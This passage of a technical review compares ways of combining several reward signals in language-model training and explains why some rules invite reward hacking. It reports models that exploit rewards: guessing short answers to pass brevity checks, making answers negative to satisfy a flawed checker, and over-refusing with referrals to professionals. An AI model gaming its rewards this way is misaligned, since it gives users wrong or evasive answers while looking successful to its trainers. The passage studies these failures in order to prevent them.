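The mixtures learned faster at first, but after 800 steps the minimum alone had caught up. The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 33.2% to 31.5% with the nominal reward and rose to 35.7% with the minimum.

The nominal reward comes from one head, so these figures compare the minimum with a single estimate. Yan and colleagues also trained on the mean and the maximum of the five heads. The minimum beat the maximum on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, lost on three and tied on one. The mean generally fell between them, and its performance tended to decline late in training. This is the clearest evidence for the minimum over the mean on a model of this size, but benchmark accuracy mostly measures whether training preserves a model's abilities and can't show whether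 people would prefer its answers.

The researchers explain the result by arguing that overrating a bad response does more harm than underrating a good one. A prompt usually has many good answers, so a model that misses one can find another, but a model rewarded for a bad answer will keep producing it. They also point out that the minimum has a narrower range than a single score, so unreliable rewards change the model less. To test this, they trained for 200 steps with rewards unrelated to the responses. Performance fell most when each reward was a single random number, less when it was the lowest of several, and least when every reward was zero.

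However, the argument about range gives no reason to prefer the minimum to the mean, because averaging independent, normally distributed errors narrows their spread even more than taking their minimum does. If narrower noise were the main benefit, the mean should have been more stable than the minimum, so the argument about overrating fits the results better.

### Reward models from successive rounds

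In all these experiments, the reward models stayed fixed while the language model changed. Developers often retrain the reward models on new preferences about the current language model's responses, then optimize again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a gold model, a 410-million-parameter language model and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. Each round added preferences about responses to 1,000 instructions.

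By the fourth round a developer has four reward models, and the study compared several ways to use them. The simplest was to use only the newest. Others took the mean or the minimum of all the scores so far. The study also tried weight averaging, which averages the models' internal parameters into one new reward model. This takes no more compute to run than a single model, but it gives only one score per response, so a developer can't use it to measure disagreement or take a minimum.

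With the smaller reward models, taking the mean was not significantly better than using the newest model alone, and weight averaging did about as well as the mean. Earlier work had found weight averaging better than an ensemble. Wolf and colleagues note that their reward models differed more than those in earlier work, because each had learned from responses by a different version of the language model.

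Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original state each time helped most. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance under every method of combining the data. The improvements had become small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

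Using larger reward models improved the mean and the minimum more than the other methods, and by the fourth round both came close to the results of training on all the data. The reason may be that old reward models were not trained on responses like the current ones. Under the minimum, one old model that underrates a new kind of good response can hold back training. A larger model may generalize well enough to avoid this.

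The study suggests that the choice of rule matters less than it seemed to in 2023. Retraining exposes the reward models to responses that were unfamiliar to them, and fresh labels can correct an error that all the old models share, which no combination of their scores can do. But if the people giving the labels prefer long or confident answers, the new labels will repeat the mistake.

### Comparisons from 2026

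By 2026, researchers commonly used these rules as baselines for other methods. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports tests of the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty over five reward models, with PPO and GRPO and no KL penalty. In these tests, each model's scores were rescaled by their running average and standard deviation before being combined. The paper's main comparison includes the mean and the variance penalty but not the minimum.

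Researchers have also used the minimum when training without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, a language model learns directly from pairs of responses. The logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gives a response and the probability the starting model gave it acts as an implicit reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several language models on different parts of the data. It subtracts an average for each prompt from each model's implicit rewards, estimated from data that model did not learn from, and then takes the lowest result. The subtraction removes arbitrary constants that would otherwise make the minimum meaningless.

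Afrin and Shihab made the most direct comparison of the rules. They gave five judges the same 32 attempts by a small language model at each of 120 GSM8K problems and counted how often each rule picked a correct answer. They didn't need a gold model because the problems have known answers. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so often none of the 32 attempts at a problem was correct.

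| Rule for choosing among 32 attempts | Correct answers picked, out of 120 |
| --- | --- |
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Variance penalty | 13 |
| Average weighted by the judges' error correlations | 13 |
| Perfect selection | 44 |

The minimum beat the mean by only one problem, which is far too little to distinguish them. However, the mean of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), averaged over every possible choice of judges.

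The rules differed more in how much they overstated the quality of the attempts they picked, after correcting for each rule's average score. The minimum and the variance penalty overstated it more than the mean did, and only the correlation-weighted average did no worse than the mean. The conservative rules would have been more misleading to a developer who used the combined reward to judge how well selection was working.

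In a related test with judges from three model families, four judges provided only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, which limits how much any rule for combining their scores can help. Replacing the mean with another rule gained at most one correct answer, while perfect selection would have gained 32.

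## Experiments that combine different goals

Reward models that measure different goals can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Projection Optimization*, a paper on training language models with several kinds of human preference, notes that nearly all earlier work combined such goals with a weighted sum, and that this rules out some behaviour a developer might want, such as favouring whichever goal is being met least well.

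Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of multiplying rewards in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They trained a language model to be both helpful and harmless, and tracked the results as optimization grew stronger.

### From raw scores to a product of probabilities

Wang and colleagues want training to make the language model respond as the starting model would if it kept only its "good" responses. Each response's probability should then be proportional to its probability under the starting model times the probability that it is good. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/β). At β = 1, this produces the desired probabilities if the reward R is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. A smaller β raises that probability to a higher power, which favours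 good responses more strongly.

Only differences between a reward model's scores mean anything, so Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Calculating the reward takes three steps:

1. For each goal, subtract the reference response's score from the response's score. This removes the arbitrary constant for that prompt.
2. Apply the S-shaped function σ, which turns the difference into the probability that people prefer the response to the reference.
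3. Take the logarithm of each probability and add the logarithms.

For k goals, the reward is

log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + … + log σ(rₖ − refₖ)

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements are independent, the sum is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every goal. Independence here means that, for a given prompt and response, whether a person finds the response helpful doesn't depend on whether they find it harmless. This can hold even if helpful responses are more harmful than others on average, but it would fail if, for example, some people were lenient about everything.

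The separate scores don't determine the chance that a response is good on every goal unless the judgements on each goal are independent. If a response has a 50% chance of being good on each of two goals, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 50%. The product gives 25%. The minimum gives the upper limit, 50%, which is correct when the judgements overlap as much as possible, meaning here that the same people approve of the response on both goals.

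Wang and colleagues give an example with two goals. One response has a 0.90 probability of beating the reference on each goal. Another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99.

| Quantity | Balanced response (0.90, 0.90) | Uneven response (0.45, 0.99) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of beating the reference | 9 and 9 | 0.82 and 99 |
| Product of odds | 81 | 81 |
| Sum of raw scores | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Product of probabilities | 0.81 | 0.45 |

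The two responses' raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum leaves their relative probability unchanged. Training on the log-sigmoid reward with β = 1 multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the uneven one's by about 1.8. With β = 0.1, the factor would be nearly 400. Whether the judgements are independent hardly matters in this example, because at β = 1 the factor stays between about 1.8 and 2.0 however much they overlap.

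### Training a helpful and harmless model

The experiments used conversations published by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had marked the more helpful or the more harmless of two replies. There were about 44,000 examples for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Wang and colleagues used half of each set to train two reward models with 220 million parameters. The language model was a small version of PaLM 2, which they first fine-tuned on the replies people had found more helpful.

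They optimized it by best-of-n, with n up to 191 (a KL distance of about 4.3), and by PPO. The PPO runs lasted 20,000 steps each and used KL penalties of many strengths, so the runs ended at different distances from the starting model.

The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores. Wang and colleagues tried nine weights for helpfulness, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the best, which was 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.6 for PPO. Their own rule has no weights to set, but the choice of reference also affects how much each goal counts. If a reply's raw score is 1, its weight in the log-sigmoid reward is 0.27 when the reference scores 0 and 0.73 when the reference scores 2, so a higher reference gives that goal more influence on training. For best-of-n, they set both references at the median score of the starting model's replies. For PPO, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile,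 because the best sum had also given helpfulness more weight.

A reply counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median score on both goals, according to a larger reward model that was not used in training. The log-sigmoid rule had a higher success rate than the best weighted sum in best-of-n and at every KL distance with PPO. The weighted sum's success rate fell once PPO had moved the model far enough from its starting point, and the gap between the two rules became very large.

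The log-sigmoid rule also tended to produce replies with similar scores on the two goals, while the sum produced more replies with one score much higher than the other. This was true at n = 191 and in PPO runs that ended at a KL distance of about 14.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of final models, because it tracks a stand-in for the true reward as optimization increases. But the measure of success requires meeting both goals, which favors multiplying the rewards. A developer who would accept slightly more harmful replies for much more helpful ones might rank the rules differently. The larger reward model also shares any mistakes in the human preferences, as in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. The baseline was always a sum of raw scores, so the experiments don't show whether taking the minimum would have done as well.

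### Saturation and the AND effect

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to two effects. One is saturation, meaning that raising an already high score adds little reward. The other, which they call logical AND, is that a low score on one goal outweighs a high score on another. Both occur because log σ flattens above the reference.

Training on a single goal shows the effect of saturation alone, since there is no second score to balance. Suppose one response has a 0.99 probability of beating the reference and another has a 0.999 probability. With β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, although people would hardly notice the difference between them and the reward model probably can't measure it. Training on the log-sigmoid score multiplies it by only 1.01.

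To test this, Wang and colleagues trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's replies, estimated for each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". The transformed reward did better than the raw one at every KL distance, according to both the larger reward model and a general PaLM 2 model. At similar distances, it also led to fewer replies with very low or suspiciously high scores.

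It also made two known exploits less common. Models trained on the raw helpfulness score wrote too many lists, as in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, and those trained on the raw harmlessness score kept telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Saturation therefore reduces overoptimization even when there is only one reward.

Theoretical work on a single reward also favours saturation. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study which reward between 0 and a fixed limit would serve the user best when training includes a KL penalty. They prove that the best choice gives the full reward to every response above some level of usefulness and nothing to those below it. For each prompt, that level equals the average usefulness of the trained model's responses. Limiting the reward also limits how far the model can move from its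 starting point, which they use as a guard against reward hacking. But their theorem assumes an accurate measure of usefulness, so it doesn't show that the threshold filters out errors.

Best-of-n gives evidence about the AND effect. With one reward, an increasing function doesn't change the ranking of responses, so saturation makes no difference. The log-sigmoid rule's advantage in best-of-n must therefore come from how it trades one goal against the other. The 2024 paper attributes the gains in best-of-n, and those at low KL distances with PPO, mainly to the AND effect, because the model was still too close to its starting point for much reward hacking.

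That interpretation is plausible but not certain, because the rule may have won partly by limiting errors rather than by choosing balanced replies. If the harmlessness model overrates a reply by 5 points, the sum of the scores also rises by 5 points, but the log-sigmoid reward rises only slightly if the reply was already above the reference. Adding the two probabilities instead of multiplying them would have been a useful comparison, because this also limits each score but lets one goal make up for the other. In the example above, adding the probabilities is enough to favour the balanced response, by 1.80 to 1.44.

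At high KL distances, both effects occur. Under the weighted sum, PPO produced replies with extremely high harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. To keep the helpfulness score up as well, the model exploited the helpfulness reward more than it did when trained on helpfulness alone. The log-sigmoid rule avoids much of this because extra harmlessness soon stops adding reward.

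### Why the reference matters

Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts of their transformation separately on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference without applying log σ made no difference, as expected, because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same constant.

Applying log σ without subtracting the reference gave worse results than using the raw score, probably because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. The table shows how much reward a reply gains when its raw score rises from 1 point below the reference to 1 point above it.

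| Raw scores | Reference score | Gain with the reference subtracted | Gain without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 5 to 7 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| From −1 to 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| From −7 to −5 | −6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In the first row, the uncentred reward is almost flat, so the improvement has almost no effect on training. In the last row, the reply gains the full 2 points, as it would without the transformation.

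Subtracting a reference score sets a reward's zero point but does not change its unit. If a reward model's scores are twice as spread out as its accuracy justifies, the probabilities computed from them will be too close to 0 and 1. Ichihara and colleagues prove that changing the rewards' zero points or units does not affect the advantages MO-GRPO computes, though the method compares a reply with its group instead of a fixed level of quality.

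### Later comparisons with a sum

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) took a similar curve from economics. Under the Inada conditions, a person's first piece of bread is enormously valuable and the thousandth is worth almost nothing. The version for rewards has a threshold that the developer sets, which ended up at zero in the paper. With that threshold, it doubles scores below zero and replaces each score r above zero with log(r + 1).

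The combined reward adds the raw helpfulness score to a transformed harmlessness score, so it is not a full product. Suppose one reply scores −3 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, while another scores 0.5 for both. The first has the higher raw total, 2 compared with 1. The transformation changes the harmlessness scores to −6 and 0.41, so the totals become −1 and 0.91 and the second reply ranks higher.

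The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on the same Anthropic conversations, once with the transformed reward and once with an equal-weight sum. A larger Gemma model judged the replies. The table gives the share of comparisons that the transformed reward won, excluding ties, and the results of removing either part of the curve.

| Reward | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
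| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full transformation | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Without the doubled penalty | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Without saturation | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

Saturation added little here. The two win rates averaged 63.5% with the full transformation and 62.5% without saturation. Using saturation without the doubled penalty produced a model that dodged questions, which is hard to reconcile with the benefits of saturation in the 2024 experiments. This may be because the threshold was zero for every prompt, which had worsened results in the earlier ablation. But it isn't clear why flattening the reward for harmlessness would make a model more evasive, so chance may have played a part.

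The model trained on the sum showed reward hacking. When a user asked about hot dog toppings, it replied with pleasantries and a notice that it was not a doctor, while the model trained with the transformation suggested onions and garlic powder. However, Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned their curve on validation data but weighted the rewards equally in the sum. Giving harmlessness more weight might have achieved part of the gain. They also used one KL penalty and compared only the final models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the transformation delays the decline in quality.

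In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that writes out a table of payoffs for the user and itself before it answers. The reward directly multiplies a user score U and a model score L, then takes the square root to give their geometric mean, √(UL). Both scores are weighted averages that include answer quality and length. U also penalizes long reasoning, and L rewards the correct format and a sensible payoff table. One baseline added the same two scores with equal weights.

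| Result | Mathematics | Writing | Ambiguous questions | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer quality, sum | 0.419 | 0.725 | 0.910 | 0.609 |
| Answer quality, product | 0.498 | 0.762 | 0.923 | 0.980 |
| User score, sum | 0.292 | 0.397 | 0.618 | 0.620 |
| User score, product | 0.417 | 0.465 | 0.656 | 0.622 |
| Model score, sum | 0.626 | 0.780 | 0.798 | 0.804 |
| Model score, product | 0.611 | 0.753 | 0.816 | 0.824 |

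The paper's main result, a 7.2% average improvement in "social welfare", mostly confirms that a model trained on the square-root product earns a high product, because social welfare is defined as that product. Answer quality is more informative, and it improved on all four tasks. The large gap on safety may be misleading, because a separate check of whether the safety responses were appropriate gave 94.3% for the sum and 97.3% for the product.

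The model trained on the product also has a higher average of U and L on every task, for example 0.51 against 0.46 in mathematics. The model trained on the sum was optimized for this average, so it should have done at least as well if training had run to completion. The difference therefore probably comes partly from how much each model learned in 150 steps, and not only from a better balance between the two scores.

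Multiplying U and L doesn't make correctness essential, because each score is itself a sum. A wrong answer with perfect length, format and payoffs gets U = 0.5 and L = 0.6, for a reward of 0.55. A correct answer that fails on everything else gets U = 0.5 and L = 0.4, for a reward of 0.45. The combination rule also didn't stop the model from sometimes giving itself and the user identical payoffs for every action, which made the analysis trivial. The researchers noticed this shortcut during training and addressed it by changing the reward for the payoff table.

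Like the Gemma comparison, this one covers only final performance. Qwen3-32B judged answers both in training and in most of the evaluation, so some of the improvement could come from exploiting that judge. Three people also rated responses, giving GTAlign an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, but they didn't rate the model trained on the sum.

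Correlated goals also cause a problem, because when two rewards measure nearly the same thing, a sum or product counts it twice. *GEOMA* (Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) first transforms the rewards so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then combines them with Nash's product or a soft minimum, a smooth version of the minimum. Compared with the baseline, GDPO, which standardizes each reward separately and adds the results, GEOMA was 1.5% more accurate on average in mathematics and used tokens 1.5 times as efficiently.

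The gain comes from both removing correlations and changing the rule, so it can't be credited to the product or the soft minimum alone. Accuracy in mathematics is a more trustworthy measure than a judge's score, but this result, too, covers only final performance. Removing correlations can also amplify noise. If two standardized rewards have a correlation of 0.9, making them uncorrelated roughly triples the difference between them, and much of that difference may be error.

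### Setting thresholds instead

A developer can also stop each reward from growing too far without multiplying the rewards. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a person's actual reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The average of several other measures of text quality and diversity stood in for the true reward.

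When they trained on either reward alone without a KL penalty, this average rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the average peaked the proxy point. The best values for the two rewards together differed from their separate proxy points because the rewards were correlated. A developer therefore can't find the right thresholds by studying each reward in isolation.

Moskovitz and colleagues' method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward's average to reach its threshold. During training, each reward's weight rises in proportion to the shortfall if the average is below the threshold, and falls, but not below zero, if the average is above it. A reward can still drift past its threshold while the model improves on the other one. In another version, the weight can become negative, so training pushes the reward back down. They found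 that keeping rewards within their useful range improved the evaluation score.

Finding the thresholds requires some measurements of the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues first trained several models, fitted a surface to their evaluation scores and located its peak. A second method needs only one training run, adjusting the thresholds as it goes with occasional checks of the true reward. The log-sigmoid rule needs no such checks, because its references come from the starting model's replies or a standard refusal. But the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores need not correspond to the point at which a reward model stops being reliable.

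*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the threshold method as a baseline, with a gold model to find the proxy point. It used only one reward model, so it tested whether stopping in time helps, not whether combining different goals does.

Thresholds on averages also allow uneven results. A model can meet an average honesty threshold of 0.5 by scoring 1 on half of its replies and 0 on the other half. The log-sigmoid rule penalizes each poor reply separately.

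Even with thresholds, one reward can dominate training. If the model can't reach a reward's threshold, perhaps because the reward is faulty, that reward's weight keeps rising. Lu and Jiang address a similar problem in a version of GRPO that applies Nash's product to each training step. They cap each goal's weight, because a goal that barely improves would otherwise get an enormous one.

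## Experiments with pass-or-fail rewards

When every component reward is 1 or 0, the product and the minimum are both equivalent to a logical AND, which rewards a response only if it passes every check. If the checks are for correctness and brevity, AND gives a long correct answer 0, the same as a long wrong answer. A sum gives the long correct answer 1, the same as a short wrong answer. Both AND and the sum have caused training to fail.

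The log-sigmoid reward is a smoother kind of product that adds the logarithms of probabilities. Li and colleagues point out that when the rewards are pass-or-fail, it reduces to a sum rather than to AND. In their version, a failed check contributes log σ(−2), or −2.13, and a passed check contributes log σ(2), or −0.13. Each extra pass therefore adds exactly 2, which GRPO's normalization makes equivalent to adding 1. The log-sigmoid curve can't penalize low scores more heavily when each reward has only two possible values.

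### A sum that rose while accuracy fell

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with an equal-weight sum of three rewards. The first was for a correct final answer, and the second was for putting the reasoning and answer inside the right tags. The third was almost pass-or-fail, with full credit for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and none at 3,000.

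Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2. The model had started writing short, correctly formatted responses with wrong answers, which receive a total reward of 2 out of 3. When most responses are like this, few GRPO groups contain a correct answer, so training has little chance to reinforce correctness.

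The table gives average scores on three sets of competition problems after training. Adaptive weighting is the alternative that Yuan and colleagues propose.

| Training method | Accuracy | Format | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| GRPO, double weight on accuracy | 45.9% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% |
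| PPO, equal weights | 54.3% | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| PPO, adaptive weights | 57.8% | 49.3% | 59.4% |

With GRPO, the three scores averaged 75% under equal weights and 67% under adaptive weights. The equal-weight result counts as reward hacking only because correctness matters more than format. Accuracy fell much less with PPO, so summing the rewards was not the only cause of the loss.

Adaptive weighting adds the rewards but keeps changing their weights. Each weight is the product of three signals: how far the reward's average lags behind the others, how much the reward varies, and whether it has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.3 and the other two rewards average 0.9. Based on the lag alone, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.3 and the others get about 0.34 each. A correct answer that fails the other two checks then earns about 2.3, compared with about 0.7 for a wrong answer that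 passes both.

A product likewise puts the most weight on the lowest score. But adaptive weighting uses averages over many responses, so a correct answer in the wrong format still earns credit. Yuan and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-Math-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. It improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with equal weights and to 18.6% with adaptive weights. Each result comes from a single run, and one of the three test sets has only 30 different problems, so small differences could be due to chance.

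### A model with a shortcut

Li and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why such failures happen. It has two pass-or-fail rewards, one for correctness and a secondary one for something easier, such as brevity. The AI system can do nothing, which earns neither reward, or choose between two kinds of response:

- A shortcut always earns the secondary reward and is also correct with probability η.
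- A real attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns only the correctness reward with probability ρ, and nothing if it fails.

If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the shortcut is correct 10% of the time and the real attempt 91% of the time. Yet the average summed reward is 1.10 for the shortcut and only 1.01 for the real attempt. The difference, (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09, comes from the cases in which a real attempt fails and receives no reward, since a shortcut always receives some.

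The same problem affects many other combination rules. A rule is symmetric if swapping the two rewards doesn't change the total. Suppose a symmetric rule gives a higher total for passing one check than for passing none, and at least as high a total for passing both as for passing one. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates then drive the probability of the shortcut to 1 from any starting point, as long as η and ρ are below 1.

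This can take a long time. In one simulation with the values above, the system started with real attempts 45% of the time and shortcuts 5% of the time. Real attempts became more common at first, but shortcuts then took over, passing 99% after about 10,000 updates. If the true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and the secondary reward at 0.1, the average true reward ended at 0.19, compared with 0.83 for real attempts. If the true reward weighted them equally, the shortcut would be the better choice, so learning it would not be hacking.

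The theorem doesn't cover the AND rule, because that rule gives no reward for passing only one check. The rule gives neither the shortcut nor the real attempt an advantage, because each passes both checks with probability η.

Li and colleagues don't analyse AND's training dynamics in this setting, but their proofs imply that GRPO's average updates would favour whichever of the two kinds of response is already more common, because both have the same chance of reward. If η is 0, neither kind is ever rewarded, so the model learns nothing.

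### Brevity and negative answers

Li and colleagues then trained language models on hard mathematics problems, combining correctness with one of two artificial secondary rewards. The brevity reward went to responses under 200 tokens, a limit that some correct solutions can meet. The negative-answer reward, which simulates a flaw in an automatic checker, went to any response whose final answer was below zero. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers.

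They trained two sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO for 500 steps and tested them on 1,498 new problems. The table shows pass@4, the share of problems a model solved in at least one of four attempts. The gate is the rule Li and colleagues propose.

| Reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
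| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| AND | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, training on either the sum or AND made both sizes of model stop reasoning and write a guessed number in an answer template, using about nine tokens. With the negative-answer reward, training on the sum made nearly every answer negative. Training on AND made only 3.9% of the smaller model's answers negative, but 76% of the larger model's.

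MO-GRPO, which standardizes each reward before adding them, collapsed in all four cases too.

### Why the AND rule collapses

Li and colleagues explain that when AND combines correctness with the negative-answer reward, a response can pass both checks only on the 5% of problems with a negative answer. On the other 95%, every response gets 0 and GRPO makes no update. The smaller model still improved from 0.140 to 0.387 by learning from those few problems, but far less than it would have from correctness alone.

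The larger model's collapse needs a further explanation, and the one offered here is inferred from how the AND rule works. The right answer is negative on every problem that produces a reward, so guessing negative numbers helps on those problems. If the model starts guessing negative numbers on other problems too, nothing corrects it, because the AND rule gives 0 there whether the answer is right or wrong. A smaller model might do the same with longer training.

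In the experiments with brevity, the starting models' results suggest why training led to guessing. Only 0.6% of the smaller model's responses were both short and correct, so at most about 5% of groups of eight contained one. At any length, 6.8% of its responses were correct, so up to 43% of groups could contain a correct one. About a quarter of its short responses were correct, presumably because it gave them mostly on easy problems. So the quickest way to pass both checks more often was to write short responses, even if this meant giving up on reasoning. A longer correct solution would have received no reward, although learning to write one might have been a step towards writing a short one.

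The final results support this explanation. Models trained with AND gave short, correct answers in 12.5% of responses at the smaller size and 20.5% at the larger. Models trained with the gate did so in 16.4% and 33.2%, so training directly on AND was not the best way to pass both checks. To earn the highest possible reward under AND, the models needed to give better answers than they did, but training stalled before they learned to.

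AND did better when the starting model could already pass both checks fairly often. Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on easier problems, about half of which the models could solve in one attempt, with a brevity limit of 128 tokens. With AND, both models kept reasoning and solved 55–62% of problems per attempt. The sum did about as well on the larger Llama model, but its accuracy fell to 26–29% on the smaller one. Both models reached 77% when rewarded for correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, however, AND reduced pass@4 from 0.811 to 0.083 on the smaller Llama model and from 0.873 to 0.235 on the larger one.

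### Multiplying by correctness

A gate is a component reward that a response must satisfy before the others earn any credit. Li and colleagues' rule, trust-anchored gating, uses correctness as the gate. If P is the correctness reward and A is the secondary reward, the combined reward is

P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus for the secondary reward. With several secondary rewards, the formula adds a separate λ × A for each one, and divides by 1 plus the sum of the λs. The experiments used λ = 1. The last two rows of the table give average rewards in the mathematical model with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

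| Response | Sum | AND | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes neither check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes only the secondary check | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Passes both checks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut, on average | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Real attempt, on average | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

AND and the gate both multiply correctness by a second factor. For AND, that factor is A, which can be 0, so a correct answer that fails the secondary check earns nothing. The gate's factor never falls below 1/(1 + λ), so all correct answers, and only those, earn a reward. Li and colleagues prove that with the gate, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of a real attempt to 1 for any positive λ, as long as real attempts sometimes succeed (ρ above 0) and η is below 1. In the simulation described above, that probability exceeded 99% after 395 updates.

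A floor protects correctness only if it applies to the secondary reward and not to correctness itself. Suppose a developer puts a floor of 0.5 under both rewards before multiplying them. The product is then 0.25 for passing neither check, 0.5 for passing only one, and 1 for passing both. This rule is symmetric and gives a higher reward for one pass than for none, so the theorem predicts that the shortcut will take over.

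In the brevity experiments, the gate shortened responses by 33% at the smaller size and 44% at the larger, compared with training on correctness alone. Pass@4 fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. The drop is a little larger for a user who asks only once, since the larger model's accuracy per attempt fell from 50.3% to 43.8%. The gate did not eliminate guessing. At the smaller size, 39% of responses were short and wrong, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone. One likely reason is that a short correct answer receives twice the reward of a long one, which favors guessing on problems where reasoning rarely succeeds.

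Changing λ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference. Accuracy per attempt stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness alone and 12% for the sum.

Li and colleagues also tested the gate on programming, where the secondary reward favored fast programs. Training the smaller model on the sum reduced pass@4 from 0.176 to 0.096, because the model wrote fast programs that gave wrong answers. Training with the gate raised pass@4 to 0.355, slightly above the 0.325 from training on correctness alone, and the programs ran faster. Li and colleagues did not test AND on programs.

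### Smaller weights for the secondary reward

A simpler response to the sum's failure is to give the secondary reward less weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger Qwen model avoided the collapse into negative answers and reached a pass@4 of 0.616, but the smaller one collapsed and scored 0.040. With the brevity reward, both models collapsed. In further tests on the smaller model, every secondary weight tried between 0.1 and 0.5 eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers.

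A small weight can fail because of GRPO's normalization. If none of eight responses is correct and one earns the secondary reward, that response gets the same large advantage whether the secondary reward is 0.5 or 0.001. The weight matters only in groups that also contain a correct response, which are rare on hard problems. In the mathematical model with η = 0, a secondary weight of up to 88% of the correctness weight is safe when ρ is 0.7, but even 0.1% is too high when ρ is 0.3 and shortcuts are common at the start.

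Reducing the secondary reward's weight during training can come too late. Li and colleagues adapted constrained RLHF, which adjusts each reward's weight to meet a threshold, and required half of all responses to earn the secondary reward. Once nearly all did, its weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and the model then trained on correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, pass@4 for the smaller model still ended at 0.035. The model had probably almost stopped producing correct answers, so the correctness reward had very little to reinforce.

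*GDPO* found milder problems with a more realistic secondary reward. It trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, which already solved most of the test problems, and rewarded it for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. Adding this length reward to the correctness reward did not cause a collapse. Lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit.

They also tried giving the length reward only to correct responses. The combined reward is then P + P × A, twice the reward from Li and colleagues' gate with λ = 1, so the two are equivalent under GRPO. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks and the share of responses that broke the limit on problems from AIME, a difficult competition.

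| Training | Accuracy | Over the limit on AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 68.0% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, sum | 68.3% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gate | 68.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate standardization, sum | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| Separate standardization, gate | 70.3% | 12.3% |

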